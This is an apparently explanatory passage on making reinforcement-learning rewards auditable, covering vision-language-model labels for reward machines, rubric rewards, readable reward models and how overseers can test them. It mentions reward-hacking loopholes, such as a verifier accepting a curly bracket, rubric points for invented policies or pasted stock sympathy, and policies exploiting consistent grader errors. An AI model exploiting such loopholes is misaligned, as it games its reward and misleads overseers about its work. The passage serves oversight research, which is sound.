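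*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the correct labels with a vision-language model's judgements. A language model first turns an English task into a reward machine. For each symbol, the vision-language model then answers a question about images, such as "Is the drawer open?" Google's open model Gemma 4 was used for both steps.

The written part was almost faultless. In 114 of 120 runs, the generated machine was equivalent to one that an expert had written, and the other six were malformed, for example because two rules conflicted. Software can detect that kind of fault. The labels were much less even. These are the results for a simulated robot arm with a cube, a drawer and a window:

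| Symbol | How often it is true | Label accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% | 48.2% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% | 45.5% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 68.1% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 63.9% |

For the window, the model did worse than a labelling function that ignored the image and always answered "no". Someone reading the reward machine would have no reason to trust "window fully open" less than "cube in drawer". They would find the difference only by comparing the labels with the truth.

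Parac and colleagues then trained policies on rewards computed from these labels. Some agents took each label at face value. Others used a belief that took account of how often each label was wrong, and of physical facts such as that a locked drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Task | Labels at face value | Belief | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
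| Open the drawer and window | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 73% | 72% |

The belief made up for bad labels in every task except closing and locking. A label's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much its errors hurt performance. Agents opened the window almost every time, even though the label for an open window was worse than useless on its own. With a different learning algorithm, the same rewards led to 92% success at closing and locking, though that algorithm did worse on both cube tasks. To find out which errors matter, an overseer would need to do a trial run and measure success without relying on the labels.

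The belief also adds work to an audit. Someone has to measure the error rates on correctly labeled recordings. The reward machine also needs extra states for the physical facts, which make it longer than the task alone would require.

Parac and colleagues studied errors in isolation by flipping correct labels at random in a grid world, where the agent had to visit six objects in an order that depended on their colours. Flipping 2% of the labels put the reward machine in the wrong state in 46% of episodes. Success fell from 98% to 55% for agents that took labels at face value, and from 99% to 79% for agents with a belief. With 5% flipped, success was 16% for agents that took labels at face value and 52% for those with a belief. At that error rate, agents whose belief assumed a 10% error rate never succeeded.

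Random flips may be easier to deal with than real errors, because a network that learns from many examples probably averages out scattered mistakes but learns consistent ones. Parac and colleagues trained small networks to copy the vision-language model's labels, because running the large model at every training step would take too much computing power. In the grid world, the large model was wrong about 0.4% of the time and the copy was almost never wrong. For the open window, the copy was right 58.3% of the time, slightly less often than the original.

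### Rubrics and checklists

For language models, a rubric item is the equivalent of a labelled symbol. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Rule-Based Rewards in 2024. The method breaks a desired behaviour into short statements about a response, such as "contains an apology" or "is judgemental". A language model grades each statement, and a formula turns the grades into a reward.

A rubric for a shop assistant that has to refuse a refund kindly might look like this:

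| Statement | Points if true |
|---|---|
| The reply gives a reason for the refusal. | 3 |
| The reply suggests something else the customer can do. | 2 |
| The reply acknowledges the customer's disappointment. | 2 |
| The reply blames the customer. | −4 |

Readers can audit this text the same way they would any written reward. A careful reader can see that the rubric doesn't require the reason to be true, so an invented shop policy would earn 3 points. But the reader can't tell from the rubric whether pasting "I hear how hard this must be" into every reply would earn the points for acknowledging disappointment. That depends on the grader, and a new version of the grader may score the sentence differently even if the rubric stays the same.

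The distinction helps an overseer decide how to look for a loophole. Anyone who read the formula for Liu and colleagues' citation reward could have seen how little it penalised citing passages the model had never retrieved. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a verifier accepted a curly bracket as a correct answer even though it had been given a narrow, clearly worded question. Only testing it with a bracket or something similar would have exposed the fault.

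Later methods made rubrics more specific. Rubrics as Rewards (2025) uses a separate rubric for each prompt, and checklist methods from the same year turn each instruction into a list of requirements. Items written for one prompt can be far more concrete than a general rule about kindness, but there are many more of them. A training set with 10,000 prompts and eight items per prompt has 80,000 items. No overseer will read them all, so overseers have to read a sample, much as they do with a reward model's training data.

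How the grades become a reward also matters. If code adds up the points, the overseer can calculate what each item is worth. Rubrics as Rewards also considers giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The points then only guide the grader, so the overseer can't tell from the text whether blaming the customer really outweighs giving a reason.

Even a good grader's mistakes add up. If it judges each of ten items correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only about 60% of replies (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Most of these mistakes will just add noise, but, as with the lamp, the ones a policy can reliably reproduce are dangerous.

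### Rewards built to be readable

Some designers try to make the learned reward itself readable. One option is a decision tree, a series of questions learned from people's comparisons. For the coffee robot, the first question might be whether a plant is within half a metre. If not, the next might be whether the cup has reached the desk. Each sequence of answers leads to a fixed reward.

A small tree is easy to follow, but it has to give the same reward to many different situations. Suppose the right reward is progress minus energy use, and each has ten levels. The formula fits on one line, but a tree that tests one measurement at a time needs a separate endpoint for each of the 100 combinations to reproduce it exactly, because changing either measurement by one level always changes the reward. A tree with eight endpoints would be readable but would ignore most of these differences, which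 can reduce performance. If the robot works from images, the tree also needs a network to detect whether a plant is near.

A reward model can also give separate scores for named attributes, such as correctness, clarity and length, and combine them with visible weights. An overseer can then see from the weights that length raises a response's total score. But each attribute score is the output of a network, and may not measure only what its name suggests. The clarity score may also rise with length, in which case setting the weight on length to zero would remove only part of the bias. An overseer could test for this by padding a set of answers and checking whether their clarity scores change.

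Neural reward machines apply the idea to automata. In the original version, people supply the automaton and a network learns to recognise its symbols from the rewards of past episodes. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) extend the method so that the automaton is learned as well. They say the result is far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact.

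The learned automaton is finite, but its symbols have no names. A designer who writes *coffee* has at least stated what the label should mean, but a learned "symbol 3" stands for whatever group of situations helped the network predict rewards. An overseer has to work out what those situations have in common. The automaton's transitions are also probabilistic unless training makes them nearly certain.

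In the experiments, agents with this method generally earned more reward than agents with a recurrent neural network, which keeps its memory in a form nobody can read. The advantage was greatest for tasks that included things to avoid. Giving the automaton 30 states instead of 5 made little difference to the rewards. With five symbols, though, it raises the number of combinations of state and symbol from 25 to 150, so an overseer can't judge from training rewards whether the automaton is small enough to read. Dewidar and Umili measured only those rewards, and did not ask people to predict behaviour from a learned automaton. The low scores for reading specifications in capture the flag are a good reason to run such a test.

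### Testing a narrow question

A sceptic could object that all these designs only move the opaque part of the reward somewhere else. Instead of working out what a reward model scores as good, the overseer now has to work out what a network classifies as coffee. The label for the open window and the verifier that accepted a curly bracket both support this objection, because in each case the readable text was sound and the error was in the learned part.

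The usual reply is that "Is there coffee?" is much easier to test than "Is this good?" People agree on whether an image shows coffee, so an auditor can measure how often the network is wrong. Suppose the designers will accept a 5% chance of at least one false report of *coffee* in 100 steps. The error rate per step must then be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, the auditor must test the network on about 5,800 images without coffee and find no false reports. At ten seconds an image, checking them would take one person about two working days.

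This calculation assumes that the images resemble what the robot will see and that errors are independent. The trained policy determines where the robot goes, and if training has led it to the lamp, the robot will spend its time there. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with images collected while the robot runs the trained policy, and deliberately include lamps, empty cups and pictures of coffee.

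A network can be dependable in a narrow role. In the access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues, using a language model to read the citations did no measurable harm. Empty symbols almost never fooled one of the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested. Both results come from tasks where someone could specify the right judgement exactly.

There is less evidence that splitting a broad question into narrow ones makes the judgements themselves more accurate. Parac and colleagues also tested rewards based on the vision-language model's judgement of whether the robot had completed the whole task. With these rewards, 2% of attempts to put the cube in the drawer succeeded, compared with 87% when the model labelled separate symbols for a reward machine. But the reward machine also tracked what the robot had already done and rewarded intermediate steps, so the narrower questions may not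 explain the difference.

Parac and colleagues separated these effects in a further test. The model estimated an agent's progress from images in shuffled order, and they scored how well its estimates matched the true order, where 1 is a perfect match. For the task "reach a red object or a triangle", the model scored 0.94 when asked about the two goals separately and 0.93 when asked about them together. For "reach a triangle, then a circle", splitting the episode at the point where the agent reached the triangle raised the score from 0.54 to 0.99. In this simple grid world, the benefit came from keeping track of completed steps, which an automaton does in a form people can inspect.

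Narrow questions still help an overseer locate a fault. When the robot fails to close the window, the table of label accuracies points to a particular symbol, and the designers can improve that symbol's detector or add a sensor to the window frame. A single score for the whole task doesn't indicate which part to fix.

How much this helps with kindness depends on the items. "The reply gives a reason for the refusal" is nearly as easy to check as the presence of coffee. "The reply acknowledges the customer's disappointment" is harder, and people may disagree about whether a stock phrase is enough. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health advice disagreed widely even though they used the same rubric. For items like that, an auditor can measure how often the grader agrees with a particular person, but there may be no correct answer to count its errors against.
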